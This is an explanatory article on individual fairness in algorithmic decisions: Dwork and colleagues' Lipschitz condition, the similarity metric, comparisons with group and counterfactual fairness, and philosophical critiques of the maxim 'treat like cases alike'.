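# Individual fairness and the similarity metric: who decides which people count as alike

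## What individual fairness asks, and how it differs from other ideas of fairness

Individual fairness is the requirement that an automated decision system treat similar people similarly. It is an idea from algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science that borrows from law and philosophy and tries to define exactly when such a system treats people unjustly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined the requirement mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and most later work on it builds on their version or objects to it.

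The systems discussed here take a description of a person and return a score or a decision. The literature often uses college admissions as an example. An applicant's file becomes a row of features: grades, test scores, the school attended, activities, an interview mark. Developers fit a program to the records of earlier applicants to find which combinations of features went with admission, or with good results at college. The program then scores new applicants by the same pattern. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, list GRADE and Kira Talent among the available products, and note that colleges typically use such systems as a first filter and leave the final decision to people. The stakes can still be high. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used a model to assess students for university admission. Nearly 40% of them received lower marks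 than their teachers had predicted, and the harm fell disproportionately on students from working-class and disadvantaged communities.

### Protected attributes and proxies

Much of the work on fairness starts from a list of protected attributes, the characteristics on which law or ethics forbids or restricts discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, name race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status. The list comes from outside the mathematics. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, take it as given for any problem, whichever definition of fairness one applies.

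Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. A postcode can be a proxy for race where housing is segregated. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, worked this way. Many features together can also form a proxy that no one has noticed. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study of Facebook that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Removing the relevant field from his own profile would therefore hide very little.

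Makhlouf and colleagues describe an admissions screening program that St George's Hospital Medical School built from records of earlier manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native English speakers made more often, and the program linked race, birthplace and address to a lower chance of acceptance. The link persisted after non-native applicants' English had improved.

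Deleting a protected attribute such as race can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars, so the insurer charges more for red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer overcharges them if it looks only at the colour of the car. If it also looks at race, it can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, and in the simple linear version of the example the overcharge disappears.

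### Equal rates between groups

If hiding the attribute does not work, one can use it to check the results instead. Group fairness requirements compare statistics, such as acceptance or error rates, across social groups. The simplest, statistical parity, requires that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. If 1,000 applicants come from a majority group and 200 from a minority group, a university that admits 200 people from the majority must admit 40 from the minority, one in five of each. Other group fairness requirements compare errors. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires that applicants who would do well be admitted at the same rate in each group.

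Criteria of this kind are attractive largely for practical reasons. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that they are simple, easy to verify and require no assumptions about the data. Statistical parity also prevents proxies for the protected attribute from producing different overall acceptance rates, because it requires those rates to be equal across groups. However, parity reduces accuracy when groups differ in their base rate, meaning the share of members who have the trait that the system predicts. It then rules out even a perfect predictor, which would accept the groups at different rates.

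Individual fairness began with a different complaint, that a university can accept two groups at equal rates and still treat particular people unfairly. Suppose the university reads the majority's files carefully and admits the 200 strongest applicants, but picks 40 minority applicants at random. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 20%, so statistical parity holds. Yet a minority applicant with an outstanding file has a one in five chance of admission, while a majority applicant with the same file is certain to get in. Fleisher (2021) gives a version of this example in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* and remarks that it looks especially unfair to the hard-working minority applicants who are rejected.

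A university could end up in this position in several ways. Dwork and colleagues describe a hostile decision-maker (the organisation whose system does the sorting) that deliberately picks unqualified members of a group, to build up a bad record that will justify discrimination later. A careless decision-maker that picks at random builds the same bad record by accident. They add that something similar apparently happens in hiring, where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether the firms invite the best ones. Hardt and colleagues point to a more ordinary cause, which is that a system with little or no training data about a group cannot distinguish the group's stronger members from its weaker ones.

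Equal opportunity would rule out this particular lottery, because capable applicants from the minority would get in at a lower rate than capable applicants from the majority. But it would still allow a university to admit 80% of the capable applicants from each group if all the capable minority applicants it rejected came from one town. As Chouldechova and Roth point out, group criteria offer guarantees to "average" members of a group, but no meaningful ones to individuals or structured subgroups.

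### Like cases alike

Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing people with one another instead of comparing averages. Their proposal rests on the old maxim "treat like cases alike". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism, this had been the dominant view of equality since Plato and Aristotle when Rousseau wrote about inequality in 1754. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that quarrels and complaints arise when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He describes a just distribution with four terms, two people and two shares, in which the shares are related to each other as the people are.

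The modern version treats likeness as a matter of degree. Any two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than the people themselves differ, a constraint known in mathematics as a Lipschitz condition. Someone must therefore supply a similarity metric, a function that gives a number for how different any two people are for the task at hand. In the lottery, giving two outstanding files chances of 100% and 20% breaks the rule if they differ in nothing that matters for admission.

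Aristotle objected both to treating equals unequally and to treating unequals equally. Individual fairness forbids only the first, so a university that rejected every applicant, or chose all its students by lottery, would satisfy it.

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that such a rule is individual because of the kind of evidence that proves a breach. They consider an applicant whom a university rejects and who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. Her success may show only that the university misjudged her. Her claim of unfairness becomes much more convincing if she can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades and test scores. A breach of individual fairness always involves a pair like this, and their two files are enough to prove it, whatever happened to everyone else. No fixed handful of files can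 prove a breach of statistical parity, because adding or removing applicants can make unequal rates equal.

### Merit, counterfactuals and the single case

Several other ideas have similar names, and writers sometimes confuse them. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) also describe their notion as individual fairness, but it relies on a ranking of people rather than a distance between them. They study a decision-maker that repeatedly chooses among applicants from different populations and sees the result only for the applicant it picks. In every round, a more qualified applicant must have at least as good a chance of being chosen as a less qualified one. An applicant's quality is the reward that the decision-maker can expect from choosing them.

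This merit-based fairness wouldn't constrain a decision-maker that knew everyone's quality, since it would pick the best applicant anyway. But an algorithm that has to learn who is better must give two populations equal chances until the data distinguish them with confidence, and this slows its learning. In the simplest setting, with *k* populations to choose among, Joseph and colleagues proved that a fair algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows with the cube of *k* to get usefully close to the best policy, while an unconstrained algorithm needs a number proportional to *k*.

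Each requirement allows something the other forbids. Merit-based fairness lets a university give a guaranteed place to one applicant and no chance at all to another whose prospects are marginally worse, which individual fairness forbids if the metric treats the two as similar. Individual fairness allows the slightly weaker of two similar applicants to have the slightly better chance, which merit-based fairness forbids. The requirements also differ in who decides how people are compared. Joseph and colleagues measure people by the decision-maker's own expected reward, so they do not need a third party to design a "fair" metric, which they regard as the most challenging aspect of Dwork and colleagues' approach. Fleisher objects that oppressive social structures affect who has merit, so a method built on merit is likely to reproduce the biases it was meant to reduce.

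Counterfactual fairness is harder to keep separate because some writers use it to define individual fairness. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) calls it the most popular proposal for interpreting the idea. In Kusner and colleagues' definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Testing this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing which features influence which, rather than just changing the entry for race on a form. The tester first uses an applicant's file to infer background factors that race did not cause, perhaps diligence. The tester then changes the applicant's race in the model and recomputes whatever depends on it, perhaps the quality of the applicant's school and, through that, the test score. To be fair, the decision must give this altered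 applicant the same chance of admission as the real one.

Counterfactual fairness therefore compares a person with an imagined version of the same person, which Kusner and colleagues stress is substantially different from comparing two actual people. Consider a university that admitted only applicants born in the spring. It would pass the counterfactual test for race, because race has no effect on anyone's birthday, but it would fail individual fairness under any sensible metric, because applicants born in April and October would be treated differently even if their records were identical. Counterfactual fairness still requires judgements of likeness. As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* notes, someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world.

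Individual fairness is confused with individualised justice mostly because both names use the word "individual". Individualised justice is the idea, familiar in law, that each person deserves to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, not by generalisation from other people. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) connects it with a different remark of Aristotle's, that one cannot speak rightly in general terms about some things, including human behaviour. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

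A system that satisfies individual fairness still does not judge each person on her own circumstances. Two applicants may have the same school, grades and test scores, though one earned hers while nursing a sick parent, which the application form does not record. The system gives both the same score because it scores each of them by what happened to earlier people with the same features. Binns concludes that individual fairness is similar to generalising about groups, where each group consists of the people whom the metric places at the same point. If the university added a field for caring duties, the groups would be smaller, but the next unrecorded circumstance would raise the same problem. Even a finer metric generalises, though a human reader who can look beyond the file may help.

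### Alike in what respect

The maxim does not settle which people are alike. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality observes, "equal" is an incomplete predicate that always raises the question "equal in what respect?" Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that democrats identify merit with the status of a free man, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence. Some critics go further and call the maxim vacuous, a charge that *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?* (Johnson and Jordan, 2025) rejects.

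An admissions office may have two applicants with the same test score, one of whom had a year of paid tutoring while the other had none. They are alike if the score itself is what matters, but probably not if it matters as a sign of ability or effort, in which case the applicant without a tutor looks stronger. Individual fairness is compatible with either view. Ben-David and colleagues write that it "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to the search for a suitable similarity function, so whoever supplies that function decides whether these two applicants count as alike.

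## How the similarity metric works in Dwork and colleagues' framework

In Dwork and colleagues' framework, the similarity metric limits how differently a decision-maker may treat any two people, so how well people are protected depends on how good the metric is. Within those limits, the decision-maker can pursue its own aims, and nobody else has to trust it or understand its business.

The paper's running example comes from online advertising. In 2010 The Wall Street Journal described a tracking network that used people's browsing, location and shopping habits to sort them into 66 market segments, including "White Picket Fences". The bank Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show a visitor. Such a system could steer minorities towards worse credit offers, which is illegal. Dwork and colleagues would leave the sorting to the network, which holds the data, but require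 it to obey a fairness constraint. The bank would state only how much it would lose from each possible assignment.

### Chances instead of decisions

The framework starts with a set of people and a set of possible outcomes, such as admission and rejection. A classifier, written *M*, gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a random draw then determines the person's outcome. *Mx* stands for person *x*'s probabilities, such as 70% for admission and 30% for rejection.

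The framework uses a random draw because firm yes-or-no decisions can hardly ever satisfy individual fairness. Suppose 101 applicants stand in a line from weakest to strongest, each at a distance of 0.01 from the next. Any cut-off admits one applicant and rejects a neighbour who is almost identical. The only firm rules that treat all neighbours alike are admitting everyone and rejecting everyone. Ben-David and colleagues give the general result that only constant yes-or-no rules satisfy individual fairness when people's features vary continuously. A randomised classifier can instead raise the chance of admission by one percentage point at each step, from 0% for the weakest applicant to 100% for the strongest.

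A university cannot compute these chances and then apply a cut-off to them. If it admits everyone whose chance is above 50%, applicants at 49% and 51% again get opposite decisions. As Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, applying a threshold to fair scores may produce an unfair decision rule. Some people may see this as a reason to doubt the framework. Johnson and Jordan, whose work Fleisher discusses, object that a very similar formal version of "treat like cases alike" would forbid sharp legal cut-offs such as a minimum driving age.

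### The Lipschitz condition

The classifier satisfies individual fairness if, for every pair of people *x* and *y*,

D(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ d(*x*, *y*).

The d on the right is the similarity metric, which gives the distance between the two people. The D on the left measures how differently the classifier treats them. Dwork and colleagues' first choice for D is statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's chances of each outcome. If admission and rejection are the only outcomes, this is the difference in the chance of admission. Suppose the university also has a waiting list. One applicant has a 50% chance of admission, a 30% chance of the waiting list and a 20% chance of rejection, and another has chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2, so the statistical distance is 0.1.

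Both sides of the condition use the same scale, so the distance between two people directly limits how differently they can be treated. A distance of 0.1 allows two applicants' chances of admission to differ by up to ten percentage points. A distance of 0 requires identical treatment, and a distance of 1 allows any difference. Later papers often multiply the distance by a constant, which converts the metric's units into units of treatment. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still presents the Lipschitz condition as the canonical formulation.

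Statistical distance can understate differences between small chances. If two visitors to a website have a 1% and a 2% chance of seeing a good offer, the statistical distance between their treatment is only 0.01, though one is twice as likely to see the offer. Dwork and colleagues also consider a measure that takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's chances of the same outcome, which is about 0.69 in this example. The same measure appears in differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without exposing the people in it. It requires that two databases differing in one record have nearly the same chance of producing each answer, much as individual fairness requires that two similar people have nearly the same chance of each outcome.

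Fleisher gives an example of a violation in which two university applicants, *x* and *y*, have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school. Applicant *y*'s family is less wealthy, but the metric's builders left wealth out because they judged it irrelevant to admission, and the distance between the two applicants is 0.01. The classifier gives *x* a 0.9 chance of admission and *y* a 0.7 chance, perhaps because it was trained on past admissions in which wealth made a difference. This difference of 0.2 is twenty times the limit. If *x*'s chance stays at 0.9, *y*'s must be between 0.89 and 0.91.

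Suppose the metric's builders had counted family wealth as relevant, perhaps because poorer students drop out more often, and had set the distance between the two applicants at 0.25. The same classifier would pass, since 0.2 is less than 0.25, even though the university's treatment of the applicants had not changed.

The second metric would also allow the university to give *x* a chance of 0.7 and *y* a chance of 0.9, because a distance is the same in both directions. Ben-David and colleagues regard this as a gap in the original definition, which can be used to identify two people whom a system treats too differently, but not which of them it has mistreated. A plaintiff in court has to show that she was the one harmed.

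### What the decision-maker gets to choose

A metric usually permits many classifiers. Dwork and colleagues point out that two advertisers could use the same metric of creditworthiness, one to reach people with good credit and the other to reach people with poor credit. The decision-maker therefore supplies a loss function, which specifies how undesirable it would be to give each outcome to each person. The chosen classifier is the one with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people.

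This search is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, and each pair adds a constraint, but standard methods still solve such problems efficiently. A solution always exists because a classifier that gives everyone the same chances satisfies the condition under any metric.

Fleisher's two applicants illustrate how the program trades fairness against loss. Suppose the university wants *x* but not *y*, and counts one unit of loss for rejecting *x* and one for admitting *y*. Without any constraint, it would admit *x*, reject *y* and lose nothing. At a distance of 0.01, their chances of admission can differ by at most one percentage point, so the lowest expected total loss is 0.99. At a distance of 0.25, the lowest expected total loss is 0.75.

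The condition limits only the gap between the two applicants' chances of admission, so the loss function also determines whether both chances are high or low. If the distance between the applicants is 0.01 and admitting *y* carries twice the loss of rejecting *x*, the best classifier that satisfies the condition gives *x* a 1% chance of admission and *y* no chance. If rejecting *x* carries the greater loss, *x* is certain to get in and *y* has a 99% chance.

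The linear program covers only the people whose data it includes, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending a classifier to everyone else is a further challenge. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, showed that perfect fairness on a sample does not generally carry over to the underlying population. They also constructed a task for which a simple classifier is both perfectly fair and perfectly accurate, but where, under mild cryptographic assumptions, any efficient learning method that requires perfect fairness can do little better than guess.

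Rothblum and Yona let the fairness condition fail for a small share of pairs and allow every other pair a small margin. They proved that this weaker guarantee carries over from a large enough sample to the wider population, but they accept that it does not protect single people or small groups. Among 1,000 applicants, an exemption for 1% of pairs covers about 5,000 pairs, so a university could treat five applicants unfairly in comparison with everybody else and still meet the guarantee.

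### Why the metric may use protected attributes

The "awareness" in the title *Fairness Through Awareness* comes from the metric. Dwork and colleagues contrast their approach with "fairness through blindness", the practice of hiding protected attributes. The Lipschitz condition allows the metric to use these attributes.

One of Dwork and colleagues' examples shows why a similarity metric might have to use group membership. In one community, families and schools steer the most talented students towards engineering and the less talented towards finance. In the rest of the population they do the opposite. An employer that looks for talent among finance graduates without considering their community will hire the less talented graduates from the first community, even if it hires from both groups at the same rate. A metric that takes community into account can treat the first community's engineers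 as similar to everyone else's finance graduates. A metric could also use group membership to adjust for disadvantage.

The classifier and the metric need not use the same information. Dwork and colleagues remark that one can test a classifier for fairness with data the classifier never had.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, sees a difficulty in letting the metric use protected attributes. If race can add to the distance between two people, a system may treat them differently even if they differ only in race, which the condition seemed designed to prevent. If the metric leaves race out, someone must still decide what to do about features that correlate with race, and how much correlation is too much. The example of the two communities has the same problem, because a metric that brings engineers from one community close to finance graduates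 from the other must also separate two engineers who differ only in their community.

### From pairs of people to groups

Individual fairness does not by itself make acceptance rates equal across groups. Dwork and colleagues showed that how unequal the rates can become depends on the distance between the two groups as wholes under the metric, which they measure by the Earthmover distance. If each group is a heap of earth spread over its members' positions in the metric, the Earthmover distance is the smallest average distance one would have to move the earth in the first heap to make it match the second.

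Their theorem concerns classifiers that satisfy the Lipschitz condition with statistical distance. It assumes that the metric obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The gap in acceptance rates between two groups then cannot exceed the Earthmover distance between them. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some classifier that satisfies the condition also reaches this limit.

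The limit follows from matching each member of one group with a member of the other, or with fractions of several members if the groups differ in size. Two partners' chances can differ by no more than the distance between them, so the two groups' average chances can differ by no more than the average distance between partners. This is true of every possible matching, including the one with the shortest average distance, which is the Earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues used linear programming duality to show that a classifier can reach this limit. Duality pairs each linear program with a second one that has the same best value. Here, the problem of finding the most unequal permitted classifier is paired with the problem of finding the matching with the shortest average distance.

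Dwork and colleagues illustrate the problem with a population in two clusters. For example, a population of 1,000 might include 100 members of a protected group, S, and 900 other people, T. A metric, such as one based on credit scores, divides them into a lower and an upper cluster. The lower cluster contains 90 members of S and 90 of T, which is 90% of S but only 10% of T. People are very close to others in their own cluster and very far from everyone in the other. A lender has two loan offers to advertise, one with better terms than the other.

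Suppose the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. Giving S the same distribution as T would require moving 80% of S from the lower cluster to the upper, over a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. The lender can produce a gap of the same size by showing the better offer to everyone in the upper cluster and nobody in the lower. Then 10% of S and 90% of T see it, a gap of 80 percentage points.

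If the clusters are only 0.25 apart under the metric, the Earthmover distance falls to 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. The lender may still show the better offer to everyone in the upper cluster, but it must now give people in the lower cluster at least a 75% chance of seeing it. At that minimum, 77.5% of S and 97.5% of T see the better offer, a gap of 20 points.

Dwork and colleagues admit that the condition may allow unfair practices when the groups are far apart. A lender hostile to S could replace the lower cluster's offer with an offensive message that drives customers away. The lender would treat everyone in the lower cluster alike, but it would lose most of its business with S and little with T.

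Adding statistical parity to the Lipschitz condition would not help the lender or its customers much. If everyone within a cluster must have the same chance of seeing the better offer, the two groups can see it at equal rates only if both clusters have the same chance, whatever people's credit records. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose "fair affirmative action", which keeps the Lipschitz condition within S and within T but relaxes it between them. They match members of S to members of T, covering T evenly and keeping the distances as short as possible, and give each member of S the chances of their matches in T.

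With the clusters 1 apart, suppose the lender shows the better offer to the upper cluster of T but not the lower. A member of S in the lower cluster then has an eight in nine chance of seeing the better offer, while a member of T with the same credit record has no chance. Overall, 90% of each group sees it. The method achieves equal rates by treating some similar people differently when they belong to different groups.

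### The catalogue of evils

An appendix to the paper lists six discriminatory practices, which Dwork and colleagues call "evils" and want the framework to prevent. In four of them, the decision-maker applies a test that gives members of a protected group worse outcomes. It may test openly for membership of the group, use an equivalent proxy, redline a neighbourhood, or cut off business with any section of the population in which the group is over-represented, even if the group is still a minority there.

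The fifth is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a hostile decision-maker deliberately builds up a bad record for a group. The sixth is reverse tokenism. For example, a bank accused of bias against a group rejects one clearly well-qualified applicant from outside the group, so that it can cite her case as proof that it does not favour people like her.

Eva found that each of these protections depends on the metric. The Lipschitz condition applies only to a system's results, so it treats an open test for race and a perfect proxy for race the same way. It detects both if the metric places members of the racial group close to comparable people outside it. If the metric counts race, or something that correlates with race, as a relevant difference, the condition may detect neither. A lender that redlines a neighbourhood can pass if the metric gives enough weight to a borrower's postcode. Similarly,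 the condition detects a self-fulfilling prophecy or a token rejection only if the metric places the rejected candidate close to strong candidates who were accepted.

Eva concludes that the framework cannot deliver what it promises until someone finds a principled way to construct the metric, and prefers to apply the same idea to groups. Under a criterion called base rate tracking, the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates. This requires no metric between individuals, but because it compares only averages, it cannot detect a swap of scores between a strong and a weak member of the same group. Eva accepts that exposing a self-fulfilling prophecy would also require other group criteria, such as equal error rates.

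The condition that similar people be treated similarly is probably still useful without full agreement on the metric. A lender and its critics might agree that two loan files are alike if they differ only in the postcode, without agreeing on distances for the whole population. Applying the condition to those pairs would already rule out some redlining, but it would not protect people whose closest counterparts are in dispute.

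### What the authors assumed about the metric

Dwork and colleagues call the metric "hypothetical" in their abstract, and they count justifying its availability among the most challenging aspects of the framework. Ideally, they write, the metric expresses the ground truth about how similar people are for the task. Where that is unavailable, it may reflect the best approximation "as agreed upon by society", which they expect will mostly be the case in practice. They assume the metric is public and open to revision.

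Dwork and colleagues argue that metrics of a sort are already in use. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades and test scores by formula. A cardiology project called AALIM looked for patients with similar records to help doctors reach a diagnosis, though they concede that it did not provide the metric their approach requires. All of these were built to compare people for some practical purpose, not to express what society agrees is fair.

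The mathematics works just as well with a bad metric, and Dwork and colleagues describe their framework as "agnostic" about whether the metric is correct. In the 2022 preprint of the paper on gerrymandering, Räz considers two extreme cases. If the metric puts every pair of people at distance 0, only a classifier that treats everybody identically passes. If it puts every pair at distance 1, any classifier passes, including one that discriminates openly. A real metric could come close to the second case, because a sufficiently detailed file distinguishes each person from everyone else, and a metric that gives enough weight to such details imposes almost no limit on the classifier.

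### What the condition allows even under a good metric

A good metric would not solve every fairness problem, because the Lipschitz condition limits only how differently people are treated. In one of Fleisher's cases, Universal Rejection, a college satisfies the condition by turning down every applicant, though those who would have done well there can rightly complain.

In the High Risk case, a system estimates how likely defendants are to commit another crime, like the COMPAS tool that some American courts use. Its creators design it to satisfy individual fairness, then raise everyone's score by the same large amount. Two defendants with scores of 0.2 and 0.3 might move to 0.6 and 0.7. Their scores still differ by 0.1, so the system still satisfies individual fairness, although both defendants now look much more dangerous for no reason. Fleisher observes that anyone can construct such a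 case by taking a system that satisfies individual fairness and making everyone worse off by the same arbitrary amount.

Räz shows that a decision-maker can also reverse the order of people's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, replacing each score with 1 minus that score puts the weakest applicants at the top and keeps the differences between people's scores the same size. A more selective method, which Räz calls folding, might reverse only the scores between 0.5 and 0.6. An applicant with 0.6 drops to 0.4, an applicant with 0.5 stays at 0.5, and everyone above 0.6 loses 0.2, so no two people's scores move further apart.

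If most members of some group have scores in that range, folding ranks the group's stronger members below its weaker ones. This is a version of the self-fulfilling prophecy that individual fairness was supposed to prevent. The condition limits the damage, since people who were close remain close. Folding also lowers the scores of everyone above the range, so it would appeal only to a decision-maker that cared more about harming the group than about this side effect.

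Correcting a violation can also leave people worse off. Ben-David and colleagues consider a set of similar people, only one of whom gets a favourable decision. The quickest way to make the decisions fair is to reject that person too, which benefits nobody. The Lipschitz condition can be met either this way or by accepting everyone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) discusses the same problem, known as levelling down, in methods that enforce group fairness. It argues that fairness is satisfactory only when it comes from improving the position of those who are worse off.

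A defender of individual fairness can reply, as two anonymous referees did to Fleisher, that cases like Universal Rejection are failures of justice or some other value, not of fairness. Ben-David and colleagues have since built a similar view into their formal definitions, which treat fairness as essentially comparative. In their account, whether a decision about one person is right in itself is a question of non-comparative justice. No one fared better than the applicant in Universal Rejection, so on this view the college may have wronged her, but it was not unfair to her.

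Fleisher finds the reply unconvincing. In John Rawls's influential theory, justice is fairness, so it is unclear that the two can be separated as the reply requires. Many accounts of fairness also demand that a person's treatment be justifiable, or that nobody could reasonably reject it, and both cases fail that test. If a rejected applicant complained that the college had been unfair, nobody would think she had used the wrong word. Ben-David and colleagues postulate their comparative definition, so it cannot show that this ordinary use of "unfair" is mistaken.

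His last argument applies even if "fairness" has the narrower meaning. A system can then be fair and still make plainly wrong decisions, so individual fairness matters less to anyone who wants machine learning to be ethical. This seems right, and it means that someone must check for these failures whether or not they count as unfair.

The decision-maker's own interests will often rule out the most extreme cases. Räz notes that rejecting everyone is a large loss for an organisation that has to accept a certain share of applicants. But a cautious organisation could come close to rejecting everyone. The university that minded admitting *y* twice as much as losing *x* gave the two applicants 0% and 1% chances of admission, and this was the best permitted classifier according to the linear program.

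Fleisher later argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that satisfying a fairness criterion, including individual fairness, is at most evidence that a system is fair. He had already recommended using individual and group criteria together, but many group criteria would miss these cases too. Universal Rejection gives every group an acceptance rate of zero, and raising every defendant's score by the same amount leaves the difference between the groups' average scores unchanged.

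High Risk would fail a test of calibration, which requires that about 70% of the people with a risk score of 0.7 go on to reoffend. Calibration compares scores with later outcomes rather than comparing people with one another. It is harder to check for a college that has rejected everyone, because the college has no record of how its applicants would have done there.

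## Why similarity cannot be settled without a moral judgement

Dwork and colleagues' framework takes the similarity metric as given. Several philosophers and legal scholars have argued that developers cannot discover the metric just by studying people, as they could find out people's heights, because anyone who builds a metric must first decide which differences between people may fairly count. If they are right, individual fairness presupposes some of the judgements it was meant to supply.

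### Alike for what purpose

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general difficulty in his essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. His example is the luggage at an airport check-in desk. A bystander notices shapes and colours, the pilot cares about weight, and a passenger cares about who owns a bag and where it is going. Two bags that are alike to the pilot may be quite different to the passenger, so how similar they are depends on who is comparing them and why.

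Counting shared properties cannot settle which people are alike. Suppose there are three applicants, Ana, Ben and Carla, and belonging to any set of applicants counts as a property. Ana and Ben belong together to two sets, the one containing only them and the one containing all three applicants. Every other pair also shares two sets. With 1,000 applicants, the number of shared sets is enormous but still the same for every pair, so by this count everyone is equally similar to everyone else. The result changes only if some properties matter more than others, and counting cannot show which ones do.

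Comparing people only on real properties, such as having good grades, rules out contrived ones like "being either Ana or Ben". But an admissions file records many real properties, including a birthday, a postcode and a first language, and someone still has to choose which of them count towards similarity.

Goodman's point that similarity depends on the respect in which things are compared applies even where no moral question arises. A zoologist who groups animals by ancestry rather than colour has chosen such a respect, and the choice wrongs nobody. A similarity metric for people is different because it limits how differently an organisation may treat them. If the builders leave family wealth out of an admissions metric, they are deciding that the university may not give applicants a better chance for being richer.

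The builders must also decide how much each difference counts. In *The Substance of Equality*, Waldron (1991) notes that two objects weighing 15.71 and 16.01 ounces differ on a laboratory balance, but both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale. Which scale is right depends on the purpose. He applies this to a proposal to give people with a college education two votes. Liberals who reply that all adults are equally rational know that intelligence tests would show large differences, but they mean that whether someone can reason at all is enough to decide who gets a vote. A supporter of the proposal may accept all the same facts and want a finer scale. Similarly, two admissions officers who agree about everything in two files can disagree about whether a 50-point gap on a test should put the applicants at a distance of 0.05 or 0.

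### The charge that the maxim is empty

Lawyers argued about this long before computer scientists wrote down the Lipschitz condition. Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, claimed that the maxim "treat like cases alike" has no content of its own. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, set out Westen's reasoning step by step before criticising it.

The maxim that people who are alike should be treated alike must refer to people who are alike in a morally relevant respect. No two people are alike in every respect, so the maxim would apply to nobody if it required that. If likeness in some respect were enough, everyone would have to receive the same treatment, because any two people have something in common. Which respects are morally relevant is determined by a moral standard that specifies what treatment certain people should get, rather than by nature.

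Westen adds that anyone who has such a standard no longer needs the maxim. Suppose a university admits every applicant with a grade average of at least 3.5. Two applicants with averages of 3.7 both get in because each meets the standard. The university has also treated like applicants alike, but this follows automatically from applying the standard to each of them. Westen therefore calls the maxim circular. He also thinks it leads people into errors of reasoning, and wants lawyers and philosophers to stop using it to explain their conclusions.

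Westen claims that the maxim depends on values from elsewhere, and that it is redundant once someone has supplied them. His critics mostly attack the second claim.

Chemerinsky (1983) replies in *In Defense of Equality* that Westen has proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He thinks equality is still necessary because we need it to recognize that different treatment matters. He cites a San Francisco laundry ordinance that did not mention race, under which officials granted permits to 79 of 80 Caucasian applicants and to none of the Chinese applicants. A supporter of Westen can answer that the wrong to each Chinese applicant can be described without comparison, since officials refused the permit for a reason unrelated to running a laundry. Even if equality does not explain that wrong, the reason was not written in the ordinance, and it came to light because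 someone compared the two groups of applicants. Westen was not persuaded, and argued in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that the emptiness is part of what the word "equality" means.

Kent Greenawalt, another legal scholar who replied to Westen in 1983, gives a better example to show that the maxim can itself provide a reason for a decision. He imagines identical twins with identical backgrounds who are equally to blame for a burglary. One judge sentences the first twin to probation. A different judge, who thinks both twins deserve prison, must then sentence the second. Greenawalt argues that this judge now has a reason to choose probation. That reason comes only from the first twin's sentence, since the judge's own standard of punishment favors prison. Accepting this argument means treating one mistaken sentence as a reason for another, which some people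 will think is no reason at all.

Greenawalt's example fits individual fairness closely. A metric that puts the twins at a distance of 0 requires the same chances for both, whatever the correct sentence is. Unlike the rule about grade averages, a metric does not specify what anybody should get. If the university kept its metric but dropped the Lipschitz condition, nothing would constrain its decisions. Westen's charge of redundancy therefore does not apply to individual fairness. His other charge does apply, because Greenawalt stipulates that the twins are equally to blame, and in a real case someone would have to judge that.

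Burton accepts Westen's analysis of equality for the sake of argument and applies it to rules. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether a protester may hang the state's governor in effigy. A court has to decide whether doing so is more like giving a speech against the governor or more like harming him. That is a judgement about which cases are alike, so rules depend on outside judgements as much as equality does. If this dependence justified banishing equality from legal argument, it would also justify banishing rules, which would leave little to argue with. This seems a fair reply to Westen's proposal to abandon the language of equality, but it does not help someone who hoped to find a metric without making such judgements.

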